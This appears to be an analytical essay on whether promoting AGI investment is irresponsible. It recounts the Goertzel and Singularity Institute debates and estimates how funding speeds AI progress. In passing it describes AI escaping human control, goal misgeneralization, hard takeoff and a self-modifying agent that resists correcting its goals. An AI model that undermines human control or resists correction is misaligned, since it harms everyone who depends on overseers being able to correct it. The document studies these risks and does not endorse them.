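# Is It Irresponsible to Promote Investment in AGI While Its Dangers Are Poorly Understood?

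## What does the dispute over promoting AGI investment turn on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Since the late 2000s, people who hope to build it have asked the public, investors and governments for money, and critics have told them to stop.

Critics argue that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, and that a mistake could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control of their own future. They say that anyone who promotes investment before those dangers are understood is risking other people's lives. Promoters reply that delay would also lead to deaths, since AGI might help cure diseases that kill people every day. They add that others will keep developing AGI even if some developers stop, and that people can come to understand the dangers only by building it carefully and openly.

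Both positions were in print by October 2010. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel (2010) answered people who had told him they hoped his AGI project, OpenCog, would fail. He rejected the view of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI. In the version of the essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he describes that view roughly as follows: anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. The charge of irresponsibility does not depend on that view, since a person can think extinction improbable and still think it wrong to raise money for a machine whose dangers nobody can estimate.

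### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophe

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for the title of a book of Goertzel's, unaware of earlier work by Mark Gubrud. Researchers still disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Some expert surveys asked instead about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete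 by AI?* (2025) has the most demanding definition of these, an AI that can do any cognitive task a human can.

The differences matter to investors because a company could honestly tell them that it had reached AGI by the median-person standard and still be far from meeting the most demanding one. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used to contain a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger. The two companies dropped it in April 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给 AI 付账单* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, and Microsoft now keeps its right to use OpenAI's technology even if OpenAI reaches AGI.

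Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times faster. They treat intelligence as a continuum and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. This makes it hard to fund AGI without also funding superintelligence, so an investor who wants AGI but fears superintelligence has no obvious point at which to stop.

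In this dispute, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. People also blame AI's promoters for lost jobs and inflated share prices, but those are separate issues.

The two main ways AI could cause a catastrophe are misuse and loss of human control. Misuse requires someone who intends harm and a system capable enough to help them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. It notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

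Humans could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they survey take human extinction seriously as a possible result, while others find it implausible. Loss of control would require three conditions together: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability to do so, and a setting that gives it the chance. Hardly anyone would build in that tendency on purpose, but it could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, and nobody could have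 told the two apart while the coin stayed in place.

People's fears about AI affect whom they blame for its harms. If a terrorist uses an AI system to make a weapon, the promoter's pitch contributes to the deaths only through someone else's crime. If a system slips out of control, there may be nobody who meant any harm, and people looking for someone to hold responsible turn to those who built or funded it. Goertzel himself worried more about "nasty humans" with early-stage AGI than about a machine that suddenly surpassed its makers.

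### Where the money comes from

AGI projects began with very little money. Goertzel recounts in the IEET text that OpenCog's seed money in 2008 came from his own company, Novamente, and from the Singularity Institute, so the critics' institute was funding AGI for a while. By 2021 founders could raise much more from rich individuals. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. According to the EA Forum's entry on the company, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led that round, and the other backers included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt.

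Venture funds and other private investors now invest on a different scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which compiles data from the firm Crunchbase, puts private funding for AI at $211 billion in 2025 and $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Quarterly funding had fallen to $102 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

The big technology companies buy stakes in AI developers and build the data centres on which the developers train and run their models. 虎嗅网 puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13–14 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are expected to spend more than $720 billion on data centres in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of the money that technology companies invest returns to them as revenue. 虎嗅网 reports a warning from the investor Steve Eisman,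 who estimates that about 70% of the AI revenue of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google comes from two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Chip companies have become financiers too. Gul (2026), in *AI's future runs through credit desks*, discusses a $500 billion financing push by the chip maker Nvidia and argues that the United States' advantage is its capital markets, while Europe has savings and China has the state. Stock markets are the newest large source of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its first public share sale, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, links a $1 trillion fall in share prices to investors' fears about five companies' plans to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure that year.

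None of these figures measures investment in AGI specifically. AIAIAI.FYI points out that company filings do not separate AI data centres from others, and its own estimate leaves out government programmes. The totals also do not separate capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm. Anthropic's first funding round seems to have been meant to fund both.

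### Kinds of promotion

Promotion is any public act meant to draw money to AGI. The clearest case is a founder pitching their own project. Goertzel, for example, listed fundraising among his contributions to OpenCog, alongside the mathematics and the design. Such a founder usually knows more than the listener about both the dangers and the prospects.

An investor can promote a company just by putting money in, since investing is a kind of endorsement. That endorsement carries more weight when the investor is known for worrying about AI. Tallinn had funded research on the dangers of AI for years before he led Anthropic's first funding round, so other backers could reasonably have taken his investment as a judgement about safety as well as profit. One could fairly ask whether this still counts as promotion if the investor did not want to attract others.

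Forecasts are also part of the dispute. Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, recalls a talk in which Goertzel argued that people could reach the singularity, the point beyond which humans can't predict AI progress, within a decade if they really tried. A forecast with that condition is also an appeal, because the date depends on the audience's effort and presumably its money. Such a forecast is hard to refute, because if the decade passes without a singularity, the speaker can say that people didn't really try.

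Governments promote AGI when they present it as a national contest and invite private investment. Direct Message News lists David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, among those who say that nobody can stop the race and that the United States must win it. A government that takes this view can act on it with subsidies and looser rules, which no founder can do.

Andy Matuschak (2023) worried about a borderline case in his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* Matuschak, a software designer, had ideas for products that would use AI models, but he was not raising money for AGI. He asked whether designing these products, or "even talking publicly about these models' potential", made AI risk worse, and then whether it did so enough to oblige him to stop. He could have answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

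### Three claims inside the charge

The critics' charge has the same feature. Written out, it contains at least three claims:

1. Promotion brings money to AGI, the money brings AGI sooner, and the speed makes catastrophe more likely.
2. Going ahead is wrong under deep uncertainty, that is, when the evidence does not support any agreed probability of catastrophe.
3. The promoter is answerable for the danger, and not only the builder.

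The first claim is causal, the second evaluative and the third distributive. Any of them could be false while the other two are true.

The claim that promoting AGI investment increases danger depends on several steps, any of which could fail. The investors might have paid anyway, or another speaker might have persuaded them. This is the problem of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply the money or work if one person withheld it. More money might not speed up development if the shortage is of chips or ideas. Faster development might not add danger if enough of the money goes to safety research. Promoters deny this causal claim when they say that the race will go on without them.

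Even if the causal claim is true, promotion might still be right, because many worthwhile things are risky and need funding. Goertzel complained that his critics had shown that something frightening was possible, but not that it was likely. His point about the sick is also relevant here, since it identifies a harm from delay. The critic has to explain why a possibility that nobody can measure should outweigh a harm that everyone can see. But if nobody can measure the danger, the promoter can't show that the benefits exceed it either. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

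A person could accept both of those claims and still excuse the promoter. The builder decides what to train, test and release, and may ignore everything the backers asked for. But the builder could not build without the money, and promoters hope to share in the gains. The dangers spread much more widely than the gains. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. The risk to outsiders does not settle how far a promoter is answerable, but it makes it harder to treat the investment as a private matter between a company and its backers.

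### Irresponsible acts and bad luck

Whether an act is irresponsible depends on what the person knew, or should have known, when they acted. Someone who drives home drunk has behaved irresponsibly even if they arrive safely. So the outcome of AGI development, good or bad, would not by itself show whether promoting investment in it was irresponsible. Critics also don't have to prove that a particular pitch brought AGI nearer if the person making it had good reason to think it might.

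Negligence and recklessness are two ways of being irresponsible. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care, often because they missed a risk they should have noticed, like a driver who hasn't had the brakes checked in years. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway without sufficient justification. The drunk guest is reckless if he knows he is drunk.

The best-known promoters of AGI are largely aware of its dangers. Goertzel agreed in 2010 that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* sets his remark beside the $4 billion Anthropic had recently received from Amazon. Acknowledging the danger protects a promoter against the charge of not having noticed it, but also establishes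 the awareness that recklessness requires. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading labs are "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026), was accusing them of recklessness. Negligence better describes a fund manager who buys the shares without ever asking what the company makes.

Knowing about a risk is not enough to make taking it reckless, though. An ambulance driver who runs a red light knows the risk and may be right to take it. Promoters are in effect making a similar argument when they say that people will die if AGI is delayed. Critics doubt that anyone's need for AGI could justify endangering the public.

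The word "responsible" has two senses here, and the party illustrates both. Suppose the host kept refilling the guest's glass, knowing that he had come by car. If the guest runs someone over, people will ask how much of the blame the host shares with the driver. This is backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable for harm already done. Before the guest leaves, the question is who ought to take his keys. This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent harm that may still come. The host has this duty, but another guest who poured nothing and is standing next to the coat rack may have it too.

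AGI has not caused a catastrophe, so nobody can yet be to blame for one, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to assign blame. Critics who call promotion irresponsible are therefore mostly talking about forward-looking duties, which might require a promoter to stop, disclose more, or attach conditions to the money. People who never promoted AGI can have such duties too.

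## How did early AGI promoters and their critics argue the point?

When people told Goertzel in 2010 that he ought to stop, he was openly asking for money to build AGI. In a 2009 interview he had put the chance of AGI within ten years at 80%, provided that someone gave his team about $3 million a year. In October 2010 he published a budget on his blog for a team of 33, made up of ten AI programmers, five engineers to make his OpenCog software run well across many machines, five people for robotics, five to build virtual worlds, and eight managers and support staff. At $130,000 a person, plus hardware and an office, that came to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough outside the United States, with more local staff.

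For this he hoped to get an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that his team could then teach and study. He acknowledged that it might take three years or eight. He had already talked to people rich enough to fund it, and many of them liked the project but doubted it would work. An AI professor at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for his optimism, gave a date of 2029, and Goertzel guessed that investors who read him would start to think about it around 2025.

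He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would do for AGI what the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for space flight. *AGI Sputnik Moment* (Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka) traces the phrase to his 2011 interview with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, though he had already used it in the 2010 post. In the interview he argued that if the demonstration came soon, the investment that followed would let his kind of AI overtake rival approaches such as brain simulation. But he admitted that building the demonstration would itself take serious money.

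Goertzel's own colleagues were not sure that money was the obstacle. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, Seth Baum and his co-authors asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference when AI would reach various milestones, first under existing conditions and then with an extra $100 billion in funding. (Because of a typo, some of them considered $1 billion instead.) The extra money moved the forecasts by only a few years. If these researchers were right, Goertzel was promising donors too much and his critics were overestimating the harm a donor could do.

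Some of those critics replied in the comments on the budget. One reader said they were "actually quite glad" that OpenCog lacked funds, because nobody had solved the problem of making AGI safe and further work would bring the end of the world a bit closer. Goertzel found it unfortunate that most of the comments were about the risk of his blowing up the world, and he replied with his essay on the "Scary Idea".

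### The Scary Idea, premise by premise

Goertzel could not find the Singularity Institute's argument written down in one place, so he put it together himself. In the IEET text, his version has four premises. "Friendly" was the institute's word for an AGI that is reliably safe for humans. A "hard takeoff" is a process in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and quickly becomes far more intelligent.

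1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

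Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other beings. His more damaging objection, made in the comments under his budget, was that nobody proposes to build a mind at random. A team would choose the AGI's goals and then raise it among people.

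This objection shows that the randomness of minds in general cannot by itself make catastrophe likely. But a team could still fail to get what it aims for, as when the coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal from training that its makers had chosen.

Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote, debated whether a very intelligent machine would need empathy. In the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one argued that it would, because an AGI that destroyed humanity would lose the gains from cooperating with it indefinitely. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, since nobody has time to do everything. The reply was that this holds only when you cannot turn your trading partner into something more useful. A factory owner cannot do that to a supplier, but a superintelligence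 perhaps could do it to people. That reply seems right, because trade protects people only while it is worth more than the other uses of the matter and energy they depend on.

Goertzel argued against the idea that human values are fragile, pointing out that they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought that if they lost a part, something similar would grow back. A LessWrong reader replied that the hard part is getting even roughly human values into a machine, and that most AGI programmers underestimate this difficulty. Goertzel's essay calls human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", which he took as a reason to doubt that anyone could state them precisely enough for a proof. Their vagueness is a good reason to doubt the institute's remedy, but it also supports the institute's fear.

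He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He did not expect one until some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level. He also had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it was. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experiment.

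His critics compared the problem to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in its untested parts. In a self-improving AGI, the untested parts might include whatever keeps it from killing people. Another reader objected that the AGI could repair itself, or that its builders could let it improve in controlled stages. The reply was that a machine with a bug in its goals would not want to fix it. That answers the point about self-repair, but it is less convincing against controlled stages, because there people do the checking and can stop the process.

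### Proof, experiment or stopping

Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. Any proof would rest on current physics, which physicists revise, and he suspected that a practical AGI would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed instead to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics and abilities, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technologies.

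One LessWrong reader thought both sides had missed a trade-off. A project needs enough rigour to avoid disaster, but too much would make it lose to a less careful one. Another reader suggested that researchers keep moderately superhuman AI systems in a box, unable to run improved versions of themselves, and have them design a safe AGI, with a proof that humans could check.

A commenter summed up Goertzel's position as the view that AI is terribly dangerous but the institute can do nothing about it. Someone else replied that AGI researchers could do something even if the institute couldn't, "by not pushing AGI capability progress". This critic thought researchers were so used to endorsing technological progress that they did not take its possible consequences seriously. This argument does not depend on a theory of Friendliness or on the claim that AGI will probably kill everyone, so Goertzel's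 objections to the four premises do not apply to it.

Goertzel's answer was that the race would continue whatever he did with his career. But he was also telling donors that a sum that was "pocket change" for many of them would let him go much faster. If his work would make so little difference to the race, it is hard to see why the money mattered so much. He could say that the money would affect who reached AGI first without much changing the date, and he did write of the "good guys" getting there first. That position is coherent, but a donor who accepts it has to trust Goertzel's ethics and his chances of winning as well as his design.

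### What the institute conceded in 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, continued the argument with Goertzel in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel described a class at Rutgers University in 2010 at which Anna Salamon of the institute told his students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked her why, she gave the argument about random minds, he gave his usual reply, and she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high. He said he had had similar conversations with several of her colleagues.

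Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting that it was an intuition, saying that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the arguments and write up his conclusions.

This was a large concession, because supporters of the institute had been telling Goertzel that he would kill everyone if he succeeded, and its director could not point to a finished argument for that claim. But the concession does not show that Goertzel was right to carry on. He said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. By that standard he could keep working despite a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and most people would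 want a say in whether to take that risk.

Readers of the dialogue tried to fill the gap. One thought the argument was simple: a hard takeoff would make the AI enormously powerful, its goals would then become permanent, and the results would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value. This is clear enough, but it assumes a hard takeoff, and Goertzel said he could not estimate the odds of one.

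The two men also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would keep a foolish goal, such as turning every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected it would, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Goertzel suspected that a highly intelligent system in the real world would not pursue explicit goals so strictly and would drift away from that one. He admitted he had no rigorous argument and complained that the institute had none either.

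### Two plans for spending the money safely

Shane Legg wanted AGI funded too, but he worried about it more openly than most promoters. On Halloween 2009, he ended a talk to 50 people in London with a slide headed "the Halloween Scenario" (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). In a blog post that year on funding safe AGI, he criticised the Singularity Institute for betting everything on a single, centrally coordinated attempt at a provably correct system. He thought "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to lose.

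Legg suggested that the institute become a kind of "AGI VC company", like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the institute would shift its effort to making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan's advantages are that safety researchers would eventually work on a real design and that the organisation funding the work would have some power over the builders. But it depends on someone recognising serious progress in time, and on the leading team accepting a change of priorities while it is ahead. A team that the parent organisation drops can take its ideas to another investor. The plan also doesn't cover what happens if the leading team belongs to someone else.

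Goertzel's own plan put safety research earlier. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, but denied that the only alternatives were to throttle development or proceed recklessly. They expected regulation to fail after a Sputnik moment, since some countries might ban AGI but others would continue because the benefits looked so great. According to Alex_Altair and colleagues, the pair concluded that researchers should put more effort into AGI safety, especially open research, before that moment.

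This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's fundraising. He wanted a Sputnik moment as soon as possible because it would pay for OpenCog, but he also thought that important safety work had to come before it. Bringing the demonstration forward by a year would leave one year less for that work. He might have replied that OpenCog was itself safety research, since he meant to study the toddler's ethics, but he planned to build the toddler before studying it.

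### Who got the money

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Their early backers included Peter Thiel, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, who later backed Anthropic. Hassabis and Legg got to know Thiel through the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. While the institute's supporters were telling Goertzel to stop, its network was helping another AGI company find its first large investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

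Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund and the philanthropic organisation Good Ventures later put $15 million into the AI company Vicarious. A LessWrong reader who admitted to "being very scared" speculated that this might lead to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, without strong incentives for safety, and asked whether there was any way to reduce the number of capable researchers. Private funding for AI of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026 was more than 500 times that $450 million.

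Very little of the money went to Goertzel. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had stopped funding OpenCog after a change of management, and his company could spare only small amounts from its commercial contracts. In 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he had to spend much of his time on narrower AI projects to pay his mortgage and put his children through college. He did help make the field respectable. In an interview with MIRI, he credited the annual AGI conferences, which began in 2008, with giving AGI research more legitimacy.

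In 2017 Ben Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET found another source of funds by selling a cryptocurrency token. The token has since merged with others, and their combined market value was $541 million in May 2026, according to *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, by Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of extinction from AI. That figure is the value of everyone's tokens, not a research budget, and SingularityNET pays developers from a reserve it kept. Goertzel told Shapira that he still needed much more computing power and was starting a new venture, OpenBGI, with a for-profit and a non-profit arm.

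### How the predictions turned out

Goertzel was right about the Sputnik moment. He told Shapira that the people who controlled the resources were unwilling to try until ChatGPT startled them. But he had expected the demonstration to get OpenCog funded, and instead it mostly enriched companies that built large language models, which he regards as a useful component of AGI but not its centre.

Goertzel's ten-year forecast is harder to judge, since nobody gave him the money. When Shapira reminded him of his old talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", he answered that the species had not tried. Still, his cost estimate of $25 million looks much too low. Anthropic's first funding round alone was about five times that, and Goertzel does not expect AGI until around 2029. There is no good evidence that OpenCog would have done better than the designs that were funded,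 though it is possible.

Goertzel has a better claim to have been right about method, because AI has become more capable over several years, without a hard takeoff so far, and researchers have been able to experiment on each generation. His team does this on a small scale with OmegaCLAW, an agent that can rewrite its own code. It sometimes misunderstands its user or disables itself, so the team now has it try out changes on a copy. Goertzel also spent much of 2025 looking for mathematical guarantees that an AGI would keep its goals as it modified itself. He believes he found them for systems well above human level, but not for one that has only just reached it. He says MIRI's theorists had a similar experience, with results that applied best to machines with almost unlimited computing power.

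The institute's central prediction remains untested, because no AGI has yet gone through a hard takeoff. Its supporters were right to expect heavy investment in capabilities research before anyone had a proof of safety. Goertzel has moved closer to their view on the speed of takeoff. In 2010 he could not estimate the odds, but he has since told Shapira that he expects AI to be significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of the first AGI. He also cannot convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind.

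These changes weaken his original plan, which was to learn from early AGIs and then let humanity choose the next step. A year is a short time to study a new kind of mind. The collective decision was supposed to make his experiments responsible, but it is now mostly missing from his account. He fears that the United States and China will each push their own AGI to improve itself faster than the other's, and he regards a benevolent world government that sets the pace as science fiction.

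Even so, when Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every developer's next breakthrough, Goertzel said he would turn it. He declined to give a serious probability of doom, offering "π percent", and said that calculating one would not change what he did. He was willing to speed everyone up because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. His case for turning the dial depends on that forecast, which is the least believable of his forecasts because those rivals have far more money and computing power.

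## Does encouraging investment make AGI arrive sooner?

Investors as a group almost certainly make AGI arrive sooner. Developers make AI more capable largely by using more computing power, and investors have paid for much of it. But a particular pitch, endorsement or share purchase may not make any difference. It does so only if somebody offers money because of it and the money reaches a developer that can use it. The developer must then buy computing power or hire staff that it would otherwise have gone without, and make faster progress as a result.

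Encouraging investment in AGI may not bring it more funding. Goertzel spent years asking for money and got little. Even people who are persuaded may put their money elsewhere. For example, someone who hears a talk about AGI might buy existing shares in a chip maker.

### A share purchase

Suppose someone reads an enthusiastic article about AGI and buys $10,000 of Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq. This is a secondary purchase, so the money goes to an existing shareholder and Anthropic receives nothing directly. If the seller spends the money on a car, none of it goes into AI.

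If the reader had bought shares in the public offering itself, nearly all the money would have gone to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees and existing holders who sold shares received the rest. This was almost entirely primary investment, in which people buy newly issued shares and the company can spend the money. But another buyer would have been easy to find. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the offering from $81.3 billion and usually means demand is strong. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of new shares privately at the same price.

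A secondary purchase can still help a company indirectly. If enough people want its shares, the price rises, and the company can raise the same sum by issuing fewer new ones. This lowers its cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money, so projects that were not quite worth funding become worth it.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate the size of this effect, though for people who shun shares rather than people who buy them. When some investors refuse to own "dirty" companies, other investors have to hold more of those companies' shares than they otherwise would. In return, they want a lower price, and so a higher expected return. The size of this discount depends on how much money the objectors control, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the returns of the shunned companies follow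 those of the rest of the market. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, investors hardly mind which they hold, so a tiny discount is enough to make them switch.

Berk and van Binsbergen find that divestment raises the cost of capital of targeted companies by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. Their calculation reflects that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth, that about a quarter of companies are targets, and that the returns of targeted and other companies are very highly correlated. Socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk adds that even with a trade group's much higher estimate of how many such investors there are, the effect is only 8 basis points.

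This is a small effect. For example, a company might build a $10 billion data centre only if it expects to earn 10%, or $1 billion, a year. An extra 0.44 basis points would raise the required annual profit by $440,000, and an extra 8 basis points would raise it by $8 million, neither of which is likely to stop the project.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against the share prices of companies that entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, the list of socially responsible companies that the largest social index fund tracks. If ethical demand mattered much, a company's price should rise when it joins the list and fall when it leaves, but they found little effect.

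The same reasoning applies in reverse to the enthusiast with $10,000. Two per cent of US stock market wealth is more than a trillion dollars, so the purchase is less than a hundred-millionth of the money in the estimate. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the purchase lowers the profit required of the $10 billion data centre by less than half a cent a year. That figure may be too low, because Berk and van Binsbergen considered large, diversified groups of companies, and few other shares are close substitutes for Anthropic's. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be less than five dollars a year.

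A promoter who persuades many people just before a company sells new shares can, however, increase the amount it raises. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares in its offering, so each extra dollar on the price would have brought it about $1.1 billion. Publicity that raised the price by 1% just before the sale would have brought the company more than $900 million, whereas the same publicity a week later would mostly have enriched people who already owned the shares.

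### An early investment and an endorsement

Suppose someone puts $10 million into an AGI company's early funding round. The company gets the whole sum to spend. That amount would have been 8% of Anthropic's first round, in 2021. It would have paid for the entire OpenCog team for two years, according to Goertzel's 2010 budget.

Berk and van Binsbergen think that direct investments of this kind can have much more impact than divestment, but only if ordinary investors would reject the project because they expect it to lose money. If investors expect a profit, one person's refusal to fund it will make little difference, since plenty of others can step in.

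This condition held for most of the history of AGI research. One rich investor who believed in OpenCog could have decided whether it went ahead at full size. By November 2026, investors were buying $119.5 billion of Anthropic's shares in a single week. So critics who told people not to fund OpenCog had a better argument that the money would make a difference than someone who now tells an ordinary saver not to buy Anthropic shares. They could still have been wrong that funding OpenCog would bring AGI closer, because paying for a project's whole team doesn't do that if the design is a dead end.

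A public endorsement can matter more than the money that comes with it. If a respected investor puts $10 million into a $124 million round and the others join only because of that, the decision has brought in $124 million. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate doesn't cover this, since it concerns the effect of moving money, not changing other people's minds. Their index test comes closer, because inclusion in the index is a kind of public approval, and inclusion hardly moved prices. But approval of a company's social record gives investors little information about its profits. When someone who knows the field backs an AGI company, they suggest that the technology might work, which gives people who care only about returns a reason to listen.

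### What the money buys

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, attributes AI progress mainly to scale. Since 2020, developers have increased the computing power used to train leading language models fivefold each year, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for much of the difference, because AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. At that rate, if spending stayed flat, developers would need about four years to get the fivefold increase they now get in one. This comparison is rough, since developers can also train for longer or use chips they already have, but it is the best reason to think that investment as a whole has brought AGI closer.

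The same figures can be used to convert money into time. Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, doubles every 5.2 months, so a developer with *k* times as much as it would otherwise have had is about 5.2 × log₂(*k*) months ahead. Twice as much puts it 5.2 months ahead, and 10% more puts it about three weeks ahead. If no one else would have replaced the $10 million in Anthropic's first round, and the company had spent the whole round on training, that investment would have moved it forward by about 19 days. The effect on when AGI arrives would be smaller unless Anthropic built it first.

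Developers put only part of their resources into training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. During 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of it for research and training and the other half to serve its users. Serving users doesn't advance AI directly, but their fees help pay for further research.

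Turning investment into computing power also takes time. According to Epoch AI's trend figures, a gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much electricity as a million US homes, takes about two years to build. The total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training compute has been growing. If chip factories were already making all they could, extra investment would mostly raise chip prices.

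For now, though, the leading developers can get more computing power by taking it from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15–20%. If those two had a fifth of the total and quadrupled their use every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply, and they could keep quadrupling their use only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI infrastructure every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

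A dollar of investment probably speeds up the leading developers more now than it will once they use most of the world's chips. But some of the computing power it buys comes from their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of another. Such a deal changes which company is ahead, but it speeds up the field only if Anthropic makes better use of the chips than xAI would have or xAI spends the rent on more computing power.

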